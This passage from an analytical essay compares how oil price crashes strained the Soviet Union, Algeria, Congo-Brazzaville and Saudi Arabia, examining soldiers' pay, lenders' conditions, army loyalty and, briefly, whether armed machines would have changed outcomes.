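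Estimates of how much the budget depended on oil vary with what they include. Cheasty (1996), an economist at the IMF, found that levies on trade supplied 15 per cent of Soviet revenue, close to Tabata's share. Ermolaev cites an estimate of about 40 per cent that values oil and gas at world prices, including what Soviet factories got almost free. In 1983 a barrel cost 50 cents at home and $25 abroad. This cheap fuel supported the arms industry and remained available when the world price fell.

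The government covered its deficit by printing money, so it could always pay its soldiers in roubles. But there was less and less in the shops for them to buy, partly because the government had cut imports. The fall in oil income did more damage by contributing to these shortages than by making it harder to pay soldiers.

### Historians who rank oil lower

The economists Sinelnikov and Reznikov list the weaker fuel market first among the causes of the 1990–91 budget crisis. Many historians doubt that the budget crisis was the main cause of the Soviet collapse. In *Collapse* (2021), Vladislav Zubok blames Gorbachev's reforms, which dismantled the Communist Party's apparatus and wrecked the state's finances, and Gorbachev's personal struggle with Boris Yeltsin, the leader of the Russian republic. A review in American Affairs likens his view to that of the historian Stephen Kotkin, who called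 the country before the reforms "lethargically stable". An oil price crash might have made such a country poorer for years without bringing it down.

Mark Beissinger, a political scientist at Princeton, thinks even Zubok gives the economy too much weight. In *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, Beissinger (2023) cites research on 69 countries between 1900 and 2011. Nearly half had at least one government debt crisis, and almost all had a spell of runaway inflation, but fewer than 7 per cent of these episodes led to a coup attempt or mass revolt. He attributes the break-up mainly to glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, which let people organise and protest, and to the nationalist movements that followed. In 1990 the Russian parliament voted 907 to 13 to declare the republic's sovereignty, a step nobody could have imagined in 1987.

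Beissinger's comparison weakens the claim that debt brings states down, but it does not rule out that Soviet debt mattered, since few of the countries he compares relied on foreign credit to feed their largest cities. Nationalism better explains why the Soviet Union split into fifteen states, while Gaidar is trying to explain why the government did not stop the split by force.

### What lenders demanded

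Western governments did make their money conditional on how Moscow used force. On 13 January 1991 Soviet troops stormed the television centre in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, and killed 14 people. The next day the foreign ministers of the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, threatened to withhold $520 million of technical assistance if the attacks continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Community Threatens to Cut Aid to Soviets for Baltic Attack* (1991). They still planned to send $1 billion in food aid. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported on 18 January that they had extended the threat to all aid. On 23 January a British minister told Parliament that the Community would not go ahead with its package unless Moscow reversed its actions (Hansard, 1991). The World Bank broke off talks on technical help.

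The US government was more cautious. President George H. W. Bush condemned the killings and warned that more of them could endanger the new partnership. But he could not easily take back most of the $1 billion in food credits that the United States had granted in December, because the Soviet government had already used $800 million of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baltic Events Upset U.S.-Soviet Summit Plan*.

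The Community's ministers began to lift the sanctions in February, when they started releasing the $1 billion, and in March they resumed work on technical assistance. In The Christian Science Monitor's *EC Approves Aid to Soviets Despite Concern Over Baltics*, James Elles, a British member of the European Parliament, gave as one reason that stopping the aid would help to break up the Soviet Union. Lenders who feared chaos in a nuclear power had less influence over Gorbachev than Gaidar suggests.

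The aid that governments actually suspended was also small, about $1.5 billion. Gaidar sums up the Western message in January as "Do as you wish", but forget about the $100 billion. He cites no document for this, and it is not clear that anyone had offered that much. In July 1990 the seven big industrial democracies had asked for a study of how aid could support reform, and the resulting report, *The Economy of the USSR* by the IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD, was about economic policy.

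The Soviet leadership did hold back after the first threats, promising on 17 January not to seize the Lithuanian parliament. But thousands of unarmed people were guarding the building, and storming it would have meant killing many of them. A year earlier, when Gaidar thinks the government already needed Western money, it had sent troops into Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, and killed more than a hundred people. Western governments raised little objection, and Beissinger thinks the occupation kept Azerbaijan from leaving the union at that point. So the need for loans did not rule out force, but it did discourage it, especially in the Baltic republics, whose annexation most Western countries had never recognised.

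### The troops in August 1991

On 18 August 1991 the heads of the KGB, the army and the police, with several other senior officials, confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, and the next morning they declared a state of emergency. They sent several thousand soldiers and several hundred tanks into Moscow. Yeltsin and a growing crowd gathered at the White House, the seat of the Russian parliament. The plotters planned to storm it in the early hours of the 21st but did not attack. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, and in the morning the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, ordered the troops out.

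Unpaid wages do not seem to have been a major reason why troops did not use force during the August 1991 coup. The long delays in Russian military pay came in the mid-1990s. Soldiers had other material grievances, such as inflation and the lack of housing for officers returning from Eastern Europe, but most of the men in the tanks were conscripts, who were paid very little anyway. KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov reportedly doubled his staff's pay just before the coup. Even so, officers of Alpha, the KGB unit assigned to lead the assault, refused to carry it out.

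Their reasons had more to do with avoiding bloodshed and the blame for it. The officers who scouted the building saw that they would have to kill many civilians to reach Yeltsin. Some commanders were in touch with his side, and one tank battalion had moved over to protect the parliament. The army also remembered April 1989, when soldiers killed about 20 demonstrators in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, and politicians in Moscow blamed the generals. Since then many officers had wanted clear written orders before acting against civilians, and in August nobody at the top was eager to sign one. Beissinger describes an army angry at its repeated use as a police force, and an elite reluctant to use mass violence. Some of the stories of refusal come from men who had good reason, once the coup had failed, to say that they had opposed it, but the plotters did have the weapons for an attack and it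 did not happen.

Western governments froze aid again during the coup, but the coup ended after three days, too soon for a loss of credit to have reduced the bread supply. Gaidar's argument fits the following winter better, when the junta would have had to feed the cities if it had won.

Armed robots or drones could have changed what happened at the White House, because the plotters would not have needed Alpha's consent. The Soviet Union made its own weapons, so it would have depended less on foreign suppliers than most oil exporters do. Somebody would still have had to give the order, and the men in charge were hesitating too. But the plotters could not have used machines to get loans for grain, and Western voters might have been even less willing to help a government that had used robots to kill its own citizens. The plotters' best hope would have been that lenders relented as quickly as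 they had after Vilnius. Even then, the $1 billion the Community released in February was about 1 per cent of what Gaidar thought the country needed.

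## Algeria and Congo-Brazzaville after 1986: an army that fired and an army that stood aside

Algeria and Congo-Brazzaville were one-party states with socialist economies that depended on oil far more than the Soviet Union's did. Both ran short of money after 1986, and within five years crowds had challenged their ruling parties. Algeria's army fired on the crowds, and the president stayed in office for another three years. The army in Congo kept out of the dispute, and a conference of 1,100 delegates stripped the president of his powers.

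### Algeria: from the price crash to the riots

Algeria's exports, almost all of them oil and gas, earned about $13 billion in 1985 and less than $8 billion in 1986, or about $350 for each Algerian. Birchall (1988), writing for a British socialist magazine, puts the loss of foreign currency at 40 per cent. The dollar also fell 23 per cent against the franc, so Algeria, which bought much of what it needed from France, could afford less than half as many French goods as in 1985.

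According to Birchall, the National Liberation Front (FLN), which had ruled since independence from France in 1962, cut imports rather than ask foreign lenders for more time to repay its debts, and ordinary people faced shortages while the rich kept showing off their wealth. The cuts also hurt employment, because factories depended on imported parts and materials. Mahfoud Bennoune, an Algerian scholar and veteran of the independence war interviewed in Abraham's *Algeria's Facade of Democracy* (1990), said that the economy did not grow at all after 1986 and that official unemployment reached 24 to 25 per cent. More than half of the population was under 20, too young to remember the war on which the FLN based its claim to rule.

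The first large protests came in November 1986, when students in the eastern city of Constantine set off riots across the region, according to MERIP's *Chadli's Perestroika* (1990). The riots that shook the government came almost two years later. Tufts University's *Algeria* (2015) attributes them to a drop in the oil price in 1988. The price slipped again that year, but most of the fall had happened in 1986, and the shortages had been getting worse ever since. Algeria fits Smith's finding that protest in oil states grew as the bust went on.

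### October 1988

On 4 October 1988 young people in Algiers began to protest against rising prices and food shortages. Within days riots broke out in Oran, Annaba and many smaller towns, and crowds burned cars and attacked government buildings. President Chadli Bendjedid declared a state of siege on 6 October. General Khaled Nezzar sent in tanks and heavy weapons, according to Mashallah News' *The Algerian spring in October*, and soldiers fired into crowds. The unrest ended about a week after it began, when Bendjedid announced a referendum on political reform.

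Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Later that month the interior minister reported 159 dead and 154 injured, while Western diplomats and hospital officials in Algiers thought at least 200 had died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Medical workers put the number at up to 500, most of them shot by troops, according to Deseret News' *Algeria reports that violence in early October claimed 159* (1988). Other official figures were 169 and 176. The government's count of 154 injured and 159 dead is hard to believe, because gunfire into a crowd normally wounds several people for each one it kills. If the count of the wounded was far too low, the count of the dead may have been too. The figure of 500 is an estimate made during the fighting, so it could also be wrong.

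Many Algerians suspected that a faction in the leadership had encouraged the riots to weaken its rivals. Fanack's *Crisis and Reform under Bendjedid* describes how Bendjedid did use the riots to sideline his opponents in the FLN and announce far-reaching reforms. A new constitution in February 1989 allowed other parties. The army's commanders, who had damaged their reputation by shooting civilians, gave up their seats on the FLN's central committee a few weeks later.

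### Whether Algerian soldiers received their wages

Algerian soldiers seem to have received their pay in 1988. Newspaper reports list food, prices, housing and jobs as causes of the riots and mention no soldiers demanding back pay. International Review, the journal of a small revolutionary communist group, put the army at about 120,000 men, 70,000 of them conscripts, and reported that the conscripts had not wavered. The group hoped for workers' revolutions and had good reason to publicise a mutiny, so this report carries some weight.

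The government could also pay them easily, because conscripts receive very little and Algeria's central bank could print dinars. Like Soviet soldiers, Algerian soldiers therefore had money that bought less and less. They also shared the crowd's grievances, since most conscripts were about as old as the rioters and came from similar families. They fired anyway, although paid soldiers do not always obey, as the KGB's Alpha unit showed in Moscow in 1991.

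Soldiers deserted after 1992, and some joined the Islamist rebels with their weapons. Their reasons were mostly religious and political. In the most damaging case of disloyalty, in June 1992, a junior officer from the unit guarding President Mohamed Boudiaf shot him dead during a speech, apparently for reasons unrelated to wages.

### The cancelled election and the civil war

The Islamic Salvation Front (FIS) won the local elections of June 1990. In the first round of the parliamentary election, on 26 December 1991, it took 188 of the 430 seats, 28 short of a majority. On 11 January 1992 the generals made Bendjedid resign, and the authorities cancelled the second round. The army put troops on the streets of Algiers, and the government banned the FIS in March. The civil war that followed lasted about ten years and killed perhaps 150,000 people, although estimates vary widely.

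Wright and colleagues date the Algerian regime's end to 1992, but if the army had held the real power since the 1960s, the regime arguably never ended. The army let the president open up politics when oil money ran short, then reversed the opening when it looked likely to lose power.

The price crash did more to bring the FIS close to winning the election than to cause the war, since the generals would have feared an Islamist government at any oil price. The FLN had promised Algerians work and cheap food, and after 1986 it could not provide them. The FIS ran charities and had a network of mosques, so it was ready to take in the FLN's disappointed supporters.

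### How the 1994 agreement helped the government fight

By 1993 Algeria owed about $26 billion abroad, much of it due within a few years, and repayments took around four fifths of its export earnings. Successive governments had refused to ask for a general rescheduling because they feared lenders would dictate economic policy. In April 1994 the government gave way and signed an agreement with the IMF. It devalued the dinar by 40 per cent and raised fuel and food prices, and in return foreign governments and banks postponed repayments of roughly $16 billion over the next two years or so.

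A country that earns $10 billion from exports and pays 80 per cent of it to creditors has $2 billion left for imports, unless it gets new loans. After the rescheduling, repayments took a little less than half of Algeria's export earnings. On the same $10 billion, that leaves more than $5 billion for food, medicine, spare parts and weapons. The IMF did not lend money for the war, but a government that pays its creditors less can spend the difference on whatever it needs most.

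The devaluation also helped with the payroll, as in the invented budget of the rentier ruler. A dollar of oil income was worth about 23 dinars on average in 1993 and about 48 in 1995, while prices in Algeria rose by about two thirds. A soldier whose pay rose in line with prices would have cost the government 67 per cent more in dinars but nearly 20 per cent less in dollars. Because the government earned dollars, most of the men fighting for it were getting cheaper.

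Military spending rose from about 1.5 per cent of GDP in 1990 to about 3 per cent in the middle of the decade. The state also paid a new force of village guards, and by the late 1990s it had armed about 200,000 civilians as militiamen. It could probably have kept its army together for some time without the agreement, since it had already fought for two years while carrying its full debt burden. But Algeria imported most of its grain, and if foreign suppliers had stopped giving it credit, it would have had to choose between buying food and buying ammunition. Because of the agreement, it did not have to make that choice when the rebels were at their strongest.

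Lenders thus gave money to a government that had cancelled an election and was fighting a dirty war. Three years earlier, Western governments had held back aid from Moscow over 14 deaths in Vilnius. Algeria was treated differently mostly because France and other European countries feared refugees and an Islamist state across the Mediterranean, and did not want the Algerian government to go bankrupt. The lenders' conditions covered prices, the budget and the exchange rate, so the need for loans did not stop the army from using force. Gaidar's account of the Soviet Union holds only if lenders dislike a government's violence more than they fear its collapse.

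### Congo: wages in a currency the state could not print

Congo-Brazzaville had a little over two million people, far fewer than Algeria, and was even less able to adjust. Denis Sassou Nguesso, a colonel who had taken power in 1979, ruled through the Congolese Party of Labour. The government got most of its revenue from oil and employed around 80,000 people. The country's foreign debt of more than $4 billion was nearly twice its yearly output.

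Congo also received only 13 per cent of each barrel's price from the French company Elf Aquitaine, compared with 51 per cent for other African producers, according to the introduction to an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' memories. At 13 per cent, the state received about $3.60 on a barrel that sold for $28 and about $1.80 when the price halved.

Congo could not soften the blow by devaluing, because it used the CFA franc, a currency shared by several African countries and tied to the French franc. The CFA franc rose against the dollar just as the oil price fell:

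| Year | Oil price per barrel | CFA francs per dollar | Oil price in CFA francs | Barrels needed for a monthly wage of 100,000 CFA francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $28 | 449 | 12,600 | 8 |
| 1986 | $14 | 346 | 4,800 | 21 |
| 1988 | $15 | 298 | 4,500 | 22 |
| 1989 | $18 | 319 | 5,700 | 17 |

The last column counts the full price of each barrel, but Congo's state received only 13 per cent. It would have needed its share of about 160 barrels to pay that clerk in 1986, compared with about 60 a year earlier. Algeria's government could at least pay people in money that was losing its value. Congo's government had to find francs, borrow them or leave people unpaid, and it borrowed heavily. Elf later told a new government that the previous one had, in effect, mortgaged the state's share of the oil far into the future.

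### The strikes of 1990

Teachers and students went on strike in February 1990. On 14 September the trade union confederation, until then part of the party's establishment, called a general strike to demand independence from the government, higher wages, and an end to lay-offs and the sale of state companies. The strike stopped traffic between Brazzaville and the oil port of Pointe-Noire and disrupted banks, ferries and flights, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies from Swarthmore College. Sassou Nguesso gave way after three days. Two weeks later he told the nation that Congo would move towards a multi-party system, and named the strike as one reason.

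In October the unions struck again, this time against the sale of Hydro-Congo, the state oil company, which would have put 650 people out of work. Drivers ran short of petrol as the strike spread to Elf and the Italian oil company Agip, where it continued until managers granted pay rises. The government stopped its privatisations and lifted a freeze on the extra pay that came with promotions. It had given up the savings it was trying to make and had no new income to replace them.

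By 1990 the crash had squeezed the state payroll. The government still paid basic wages, but it was withholding pay for promotions and trying to cut staff. Events abroad also helped the strikers. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen the year before, and Congo was losing its Soviet support. James Phillips, then the American ambassador, told ADST that these changes had encouraged the unions and that the regime could no longer convincingly justify its hold on power.

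### The conference that took the president's powers

Opposition leaders demanded a national conference of parties, unions, churches and associations, like the one that had already brought down a government in Benin. Sassou Nguesso resisted but had to call one. It met in Brazzaville from 25 February to 10 June 1991 with 1,100 delegates, including Kouvouama, who recounts it in *Conférence nationale et modernité religieuse au Congo* (1998). The conference declared itself sovereign, meaning that its decisions bound the president. Radio and television broadcast the sessions live, so people in markets and buses could hear delegates accuse the country's rulers of theft and murder.

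The chairman, the Catholic bishop Ernest Kombo, gave every delegate a small Bible and invited them to pray for peace at the end of each day. When the conference ended, all the participants, including President Sassou Nguesso, washed their hands in public as a sign of reconciliation. By then the conference had made him a figurehead and given his powers to a prime minister, André Milongo, a former World Bank official. In the election of August 1992 Sassou Nguesso did not reach the second round, and Pascal Lissouba became president. Sundberg (1999), an anthropologist who lived in Brazzaville at the time, also describes the conference as free of bloodshed.

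### Why the Congolese army stood aside

Phillips recalled that during the strikes the security forces seemed unwilling or unable to crack down as they had in the past. The evidence mostly suggests they were unwilling. General Jean-Marie Mokoko, chief of staff since 1987, tried to keep the army out of party politics, and in 1991 he took charge of security for the conference. He came from the same northern region as the president and had every opportunity to act for him. IFES, an American organisation that assessed the country for elections later that year, reported that the army had been "neutralized" and that the forces of repression were under control or disbanded.

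Ordinary soldiers may have been reluctant too. Clark, an American political scientist, writes in his lecture slides *The Failure of Congo's Experiment with Democracy in the 1990s* that many soldiers refused to fire on civilians during that decade. He also credits Mokoko and another general, Raymond Damase Ngollo, with mediating between politicians after 1993. He concludes that the army mirrored Congolese society and was not the main reason democracy failed.

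Pay probably mattered less than the commanders' choices. Clark lists a lack of funding among the army's problems, and soldiers probably did not escape all of the cuts. But the unrest of 1990 came from unions and civilian opposition, and no pay mutiny forced the president to call the conference. According to Phillips, the treasury was empty when Milongo took office. Sassou Nguesso had lost his powers by then, so the worst shortage of money hit the civilians who replaced him. In 1993 Lissouba was so anxious to pay civil servants before an election that he sold some of the state's future oil to the American company Occidental for $150 million.

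The army also acted quickly when it had a grievance of its own, in this case over who commanded it, not over wages. In January 1992 Milongo gave a senior defence post to a colonel implicated in an earlier plot against Sassou Nguesso and replaced several commanders. Soldiers seized the airport and the radio and television stations, killed several of Milongo's supporters, and demanded his resignation. He went into hiding, the colonel stepped down, and Milongo appointed a defence minister whom the army would accept.

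So the soldiers who had stood aside for the conference would not use force to save a party that had lost its self-confidence, but they did use it to protect their own positions. In December 1992 Lissouba's presidential guard, whose men he had chosen himself, also fired on demonstrators, killing three people according to Clark (2008), in *The Failure of Democracy in the Republic of Congo*, or about a dozen according to Phillips.

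### Soldiers without pay and soldiers facing crowds

Two nearby countries, Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and Niger, showed more clearly what soldiers do when they really have no pay. Neither exported much oil. Zaire depended largely on copper and Niger on uranium, and both had lost mineral income. In both countries, soldiers rebelled over money.

In September 1991 soldiers in Zaire looted shops after a pay dispute, and civilians joined in. National radio reported 12 deaths and dozens of injuries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zaire Army Riots Test Regime*. President Mobutu Sese Seko appointed an opposition leader, Étienne Tshisekedi, as prime minister and dismissed him within weeks. In January 1993 Mobutu paid his troops in new five-million-zaire notes. Tshisekedi had declared the notes worthless, traders refused to take them, and the soldiers looted again.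 Hundreds of people died. Mobutu remained president until 1997.

Niger's army of 3,200 men mutinied in February 1992. Soldiers seized the state radio station and held the interior minister and the head of the interim ruling body for six hours, then released them after being promised back pay (Los Angeles Times, *Niger Soldiers Mutiny, Seize 2 Officials and State Radio Station*). Hours later they took the radio station again. Thousands of students marched against them. The civilian government survived and held elections the following year.

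| Country and date | Soldiers' pay | What the soldiers did | What happened to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, October 1988 | No sign of arrears | Fired on rioters | The president stayed and allowed other parties |
| Congo, 1990–1991 | Army short of funds, but no known pay mutiny | Stayed out of the dispute | The president lost his powers |
| Zaire, September 1991 | Pay dispute | Looted the capital | The president stayed for almost six more years |
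| Niger, February 1992 | Unpaid | Seized the radio station and two leaders | The interim government stayed |

Four cases can't establish a rule, and the last two rows compare a dictator, Mobutu, with civilian leaders in Niger who were preparing for elections. But the table does not support the common view that a ruler falls when he stops paying his soldiers. The unpaid soldiers wanted money, which their leaders could promise or print. Looting also turned civilians who might have joined the soldiers against them. Congo's president fell because crowds and strikers wanted a different government and the army would not help him resist them. More money for the army could not have met that demand.

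Unpaid soldiers still harm a ruler over a longer period. Mobutu's army looted and sold its equipment, and it hardly fought when rebels crossed the country in 1996 and 1997. In Congo-Brazzaville, much of the regular army either joined Sassou Nguesso or left its posts when he fought Lissouba in 1997, and he won with the help of Angolan troops. Both presidents had weak armies by then, and a rival with an outside ally could defeat them. Wright and colleagues similarly found that a loss of oil income makes a takeover by another autocracy more likely, although neither defeat resulted simply from the price of oil or copper.

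Even in Congo, a place on the army's payroll remained worth having. Former militiamen mutinied there in 1992, 1995 and 1996. IPS, a news agency, reported a later mutiny at a training centre, in which they demanded to join the army as sergeants and blocked the railway between Brazzaville and Pointe-Noire. They probably would not have done this if the army never paid its soldiers.

Pay does not fully explain why Algerian soldiers fired and Congolese soldiers did not. Algeria's generals had chosen presidents since the 1960s and had much to lose, while Mokoko seems to have thought that the army would do better outside politics. The Algerian riots also came a year before the fall of the Berlin Wall, and the Congolese strikes a year after it. Algerian rioters attacked buildings, which gave the army a reason to send tanks. In Congo, much of the pressure came from strikers such as bank clerks and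 ferry crews, and shooting would have been a poor way to get them back to work.

### What machines would have changed

Armed machines would have added little in Algeria in 1988, because the soldiers obeyed orders. They might have spared the generals some of the shame that followed, and so perhaps made them less willing to accept other parties. Machines would have been more useful after 1992, since a drone cannot desert to the rebels and a robot guard would not have killed Boudiaf out of belief. But until 1994 debt payments took most of the dollars needed to buy them, whereas conscripts were paid in dinars, so buying machines would have made the government depend even more on the IMF or France. In Congo, Sassou Nguesso could have put armed machines outside the conference hall without asking General Mokoko, provided that someone other than Mokoko controlled them. The machines could have closed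 the conference and shot its delegates, and cameras might have helped him arrest the union leaders before the strike began. But machines could not have run the banks, the ferries or the oil company, or refilled the treasury. After January 1992, anyone who seized the control room would have been better armed than the soldiers who took the radio station.

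## Saudi Arabia and its Gulf neighbours in both crashes

The Al Saud family ruled Saudi Arabia before and after both price crashes. The country had saved much more by 2014 than it had when its income began to fall in the early 1980s, so comparing the two crashes gives some idea of how savings help a ruler. The comparison is imperfect because the country also had far more people to support in 2014.

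### The 1980s

Saudi income fell long before the price collapsed in 1986, because the kingdom was selling less oil. Oil exports earned $111 billion in 1981 and $45 billion in 1983, according to *The Woeful State of Saudi Finances* (1995), published by the Jerusalem Center, an Israeli research institute. By 1989 they earned $24 billion.

Estimates of Saudi savings differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Arabia Will Borrow to Finance Budget* puts the reserves at nearly $190 billion at their peak, enough for more than two years of spending at the 1981–82 rate. Hertog's *Gulf Economies* (2009) estimates that the kingdom's overseas savings in 1981 would have paid for little more than one annual budget. Bad loans may explain part of the gap. MERIP's *The Saudi Economy a Few Years Yet Until Doomsday* (1993) reports that $45–50 billion of the official $72 billion in reserves was loans to Iraq and other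 countries that were not repaying them.

By early 1986 the Saudi government's budget was five months late, and King Fahd warned of "extremely critical circumstances" if prices stayed low, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. In 1987 the deficit reached a quarter of GDP, according to the data company CEIC. By the start of 1988 the government had spent almost half of its reserves, and it announced that it would borrow for the first time in 25 years. Its domestic debt rose from nothing in 1987 to $74 billion at the end of 1993. With another $20 billion owed abroad, the total was about 78 per cent of GDP.

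The government cut building projects first and most deeply. Spending on roads, ports, power stations and hospitals fell from $35 billion in 1981 to about $12 billion a year in the later 1980s. Aid to poorer Arab countries fell from more than $7 billion a year to less than $2 billion. The official military budget fell from $18–19 billion to $14 billion, but the kingdom was also paying Britain for weapons outside the budget, with 500,000 barrels of oil a day. At $15 a barrel, that oil was worth about $2.7 billion a year, so the actual military cut may have been less than $2 billion.

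Salaries and subsidies hardly changed. The payroll kept growing until the king froze hiring and promotions in the 1988 budget, and he promised to keep spending on the army and internal security high. In the early 1990s the treasury began to pay its bills late, and some contractors waited 15 months. When the kingdom could not meet $9.2 billion of payments to American arms makers due in 1994 and 1995, the US government arranged for commercial banks to lend most of the money to a company set up for the purpose, which kept the debt out of the Saudi accounts.

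These cuts fell mainly on people who could not easily protest. Most of the contractors were foreign, and so were nearly all their workers, whom the government could send home. Saudis felt the crash more gradually than Algerians. The Jerusalem Center calculates that consumption per person fell by about a sixth between 1983 and 1992, and graduate unemployment was 25 per cent in 1993 by one estimate. Liberals and clerics petitioned the king for reform after the Gulf War of 1990–91, but many of them were angrier about the American troops in the country than about the budget. In 1992 Fahd promised a consultative council, the Shura, whose members he would appoint.

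### From 2014

The Saudi government saved more in the boom of the 2000s than in the boom of the 1970s, when it spent almost everything it earned. Between 1969 and 1976 its income grew by 57 per cent a year and its spending by 55 per cent. Between 2002 and 2008, by Hertog's figures, income grew by 31.5 per cent a year and spending by 14 per cent. By early 2009 Saudi Arabia had enough savings to cover more than three years of spending, Qatar more than two, Kuwait more than four and the United Arab Emirates more than five.

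Saudi Arabia's oil revenue fell by more than half in 2009, from 983 billion riyals to 434 billion, according to the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Government Revenues and Expenditures (Actual)*. But the government raised its spending by 15 per cent that year, which it could not have done in 1986.

The 2014 crash lasted longer. Total state revenue fell from $279 billion in 2014 to $138 billion in 2016, according to the Arab Bankers Association's *Saudi budgets 2012-2021*. Reserves had peaked at more than $735 billion, equal to well over two years of spending, and fell by over a third within three years, according to *Saudi Arabia blows through foreign reserves as budget woes mount*, a 2020 news report. In the first half of 2015 the government withdrew $13.7 billion a month from its accounts. It started selling bonds that June, and by August withdrawals were down to $1.9 billion, according to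 MEED's *Tough decisions ahead for Saudi spending plans*. The government could borrow easily because it had paid off its old debts over a generation.

| | 1980s crash | 2014 crash |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Oil exports: $111bn (1981) to $24bn (1989) | All state revenue: $279bn (2014) to $138bn (2016) |
| Savings at the start | One to two years of spending | Well over two years of spending |
| Spending | $84bn (1981–82) to a planned $38bn (1988) | $267bn (2015) to $221bn (2016) |
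| Debt | About 78% of GDP by the end of 1993 | 17% of GDP by the end of 2017 |
| State employees | Freeze on hiring and promotions | Allowances cut for seven months |

After the 2014 crash, the Saudi government's revenue halved, but its savings allowed it to limit spending cuts to about a sixth. In the 1980s it had to cut spending by more than half. The ruling family kept power and protected basic pay both times, even though the government had smaller savings and lost more income in the 1980s. The savings therefore did more for contractors and the wider economy than for the family's hold on power.

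### Allowances, and what the military cut consisted of

After 2014 the government again cut capital spending first, and it paid construction firms late. The Saudi Binladin Group, the country's best-known builder, dismissed tens of thousands of workers, and in 2016 some who had not received their wages set fire to buses in Mecca. The workers were mostly foreigners, so the government could treat the unrest as a labour dispute.

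In September 2016 the cuts reached state employees, who made up about two thirds of working Saudis. Ministers lost 20 per cent of their salaries and members of the Shura council 15 per cent of some perks, according to International Business Times UK's *Saudi Arabia unveils first public sector pay cuts amid low oil prices*. Lower-ranking staff lost bonuses and allowances, which for many were a large part of their income. The government also began to pay salaries by the Western calendar, according to Preceden's *Saudi Vision 2030*, an unsigned online timeline. The Western year is about 11 days longer than the Islamic year, so 12 monthly salaries had to cover more days, a cut of about 3 per cent in basic pay.

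King Salman restored the allowances in April 2017. His decree covered "civil servants and military staff", according to CIPD, a British association of personnel managers, so at least some soldiers had lost theirs. He added two months' salary for those fighting in Yemen. The government said it could restore the allowances because the deficit was smaller than expected. Anonymous Twitter users had also called for protests the day before the decree, and although hardly anyone turned up, the king may have wanted to prevent another attempt. Hertog had written in 2009 that no Gulf state had ever managed to reduce its public payroll, and the episode fits his claim.

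Saudi military spending fell by $25.8 billion in 2016. Lost allowances cannot explain much of this, because they stopped only in the autumn. The fall was also too large to have come mainly from pay, since it would be more than $50,000 each if spread over 500,000 soldiers, guardsmen and police. Some of it was the end of a one-off expense, the two extra months' pay that Salman gave soldiers and civil servants when he became king in January 2015. The rest probably came from cuts to weapons and construction and from delayed payments, as in the 1990s. The exact split is unknown. MEED pointed out in 2015 that the published budget did not include military spending, and that it was not clear how much the kingdom was spending.

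### New taxes and political rights

According to rentier state theory, new taxes should bring political demands. In 1993 MERIP predicted that any meaningful tax in Saudi Arabia would lead to demands for "a more open accounting of the kingdom's finances".

In January 1988 Fahd decreed an income tax of up to 30 per cent on foreign residents and 45 per cent on foreign companies. Foreign residents could not demand a parliament in return, but they could leave, and the kingdom had nobody to replace its foreign doctors. The entire medical staff of one Riyadh hospital threatened to resign, according to Time magazine, and Fahd withdrew the decree within 48 hours. On 18 January he also dropped new surcharges on public utilities, according to MEES's *King Fahd Suspends more Austerity Measures* (1988).

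After the second crash the government went further, approving a 5 per cent value-added tax in June 2016, according to TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia rules out tax on expat remittances* (2016). It introduced the tax in January 2018 and tripled the rate in July 2020. It also charged employers fees for foreign workers but later waived them for industrial firms, according to OER Live's *Saudi Arabia to Waive 'Expat Fees' for Industrial Companies*. Non-oil revenue rose from 166 billion riyals in 2015 to 505 billion in 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia projects 2027 budget deficit at 3.6% of GDP*, although this includes fees and investment income as well as taxes.

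No political rights followed the new taxes. The king still appoints the Shura council, and the last nationwide elections, for municipal councils with few powers, took place in 2015, before the taxes. Women gained the right to drive in 2018, but that year the police arrested several of the women who had campaigned for it. During the price slump, the journalist Jamal Khashoggi said in World Oil's *Saudis get that 1998 feeling as lower oil price threatens wealth* that officials could do many things before "touching the livelihood of ordinary Saudis". Saudi agents killed him in Istanbul in October 2018, after he became a critic of the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman.

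The government also paid many citizens back. It gave poorer households a cash allowance, and when people complained about prices in the first week of the value-added tax, the king granted state employees 1,000 riyals ($267) a month for a year. The grant cost about as much as the tax raised in 2018. Daoud notes that the crown prince presented taxes as a way of recovering money from foreigners and spending it on Saudis. A tax offset by such payments is a weak test of the theory because it takes little from citizens on balance. Heavier taxes might still lead to demands, but Saudis would find it dangerous to voice them.

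MERIP's narrower prediction partly came true. The finance ministry now publishes quarterly accounts, and budget estimates months in advance. But this is more likely due to bond buyers than to taxpayers, since the government started borrowing abroad in 2016.

Kuwait does not fit the theory either. It had no value-added tax and got more than 90 per cent of its revenue from oil, yet its lively parliament summoned ministers to answer questions about corruption, as al Khouri describes in *Kuwait* (2008). The emir suspended that parliament in May 2024 for up to four years. Kuwaitis were not paying taxes when they gained their parliament, and what they paid had not changed when they lost it. In Bahrain the authorities dissolved the main opposition party in 2016 and introduced a value-added tax three years later.

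### Gulf budgets in late 2026

Saudi finances were weakening before war in the Gulf disrupted exports through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Oil revenue fell by 20 per cent in 2025, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia posts deficit of $25.28bln in Q4 2025, finance ministry says*. The government now expects a deficit of 245 billion riyals ($65 billion) for 2026, up from a planned 165 billion, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia approves $371bn budget as non-oil growth slows* (2026). It covered the first half's deficit of 160 billion riyals entirely by borrowing, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site. Spending in the second quarter was 11 per cent higher than a year earlier.

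The budget for 2027, which the cabinet approved on 24 November, keeps the deficit at 191 billion riyals. Military spending rises by 2.2 per cent to 263 billion, and the finance minister said there would be no fixed ceiling if operations needed more, according to Fakti's *Saudi Arabia approves budget with a $50.7 billion deficit*. The Houthi movement in Yemen was firing missiles at Riyadh's financial district that month. The government has reduced funding for the Line, a planned city in the desert, and for the Mukaab, a giant cube-shaped building in Riyadh. It expects public debt to reach 36 per cent of GDP by the end of 2027.

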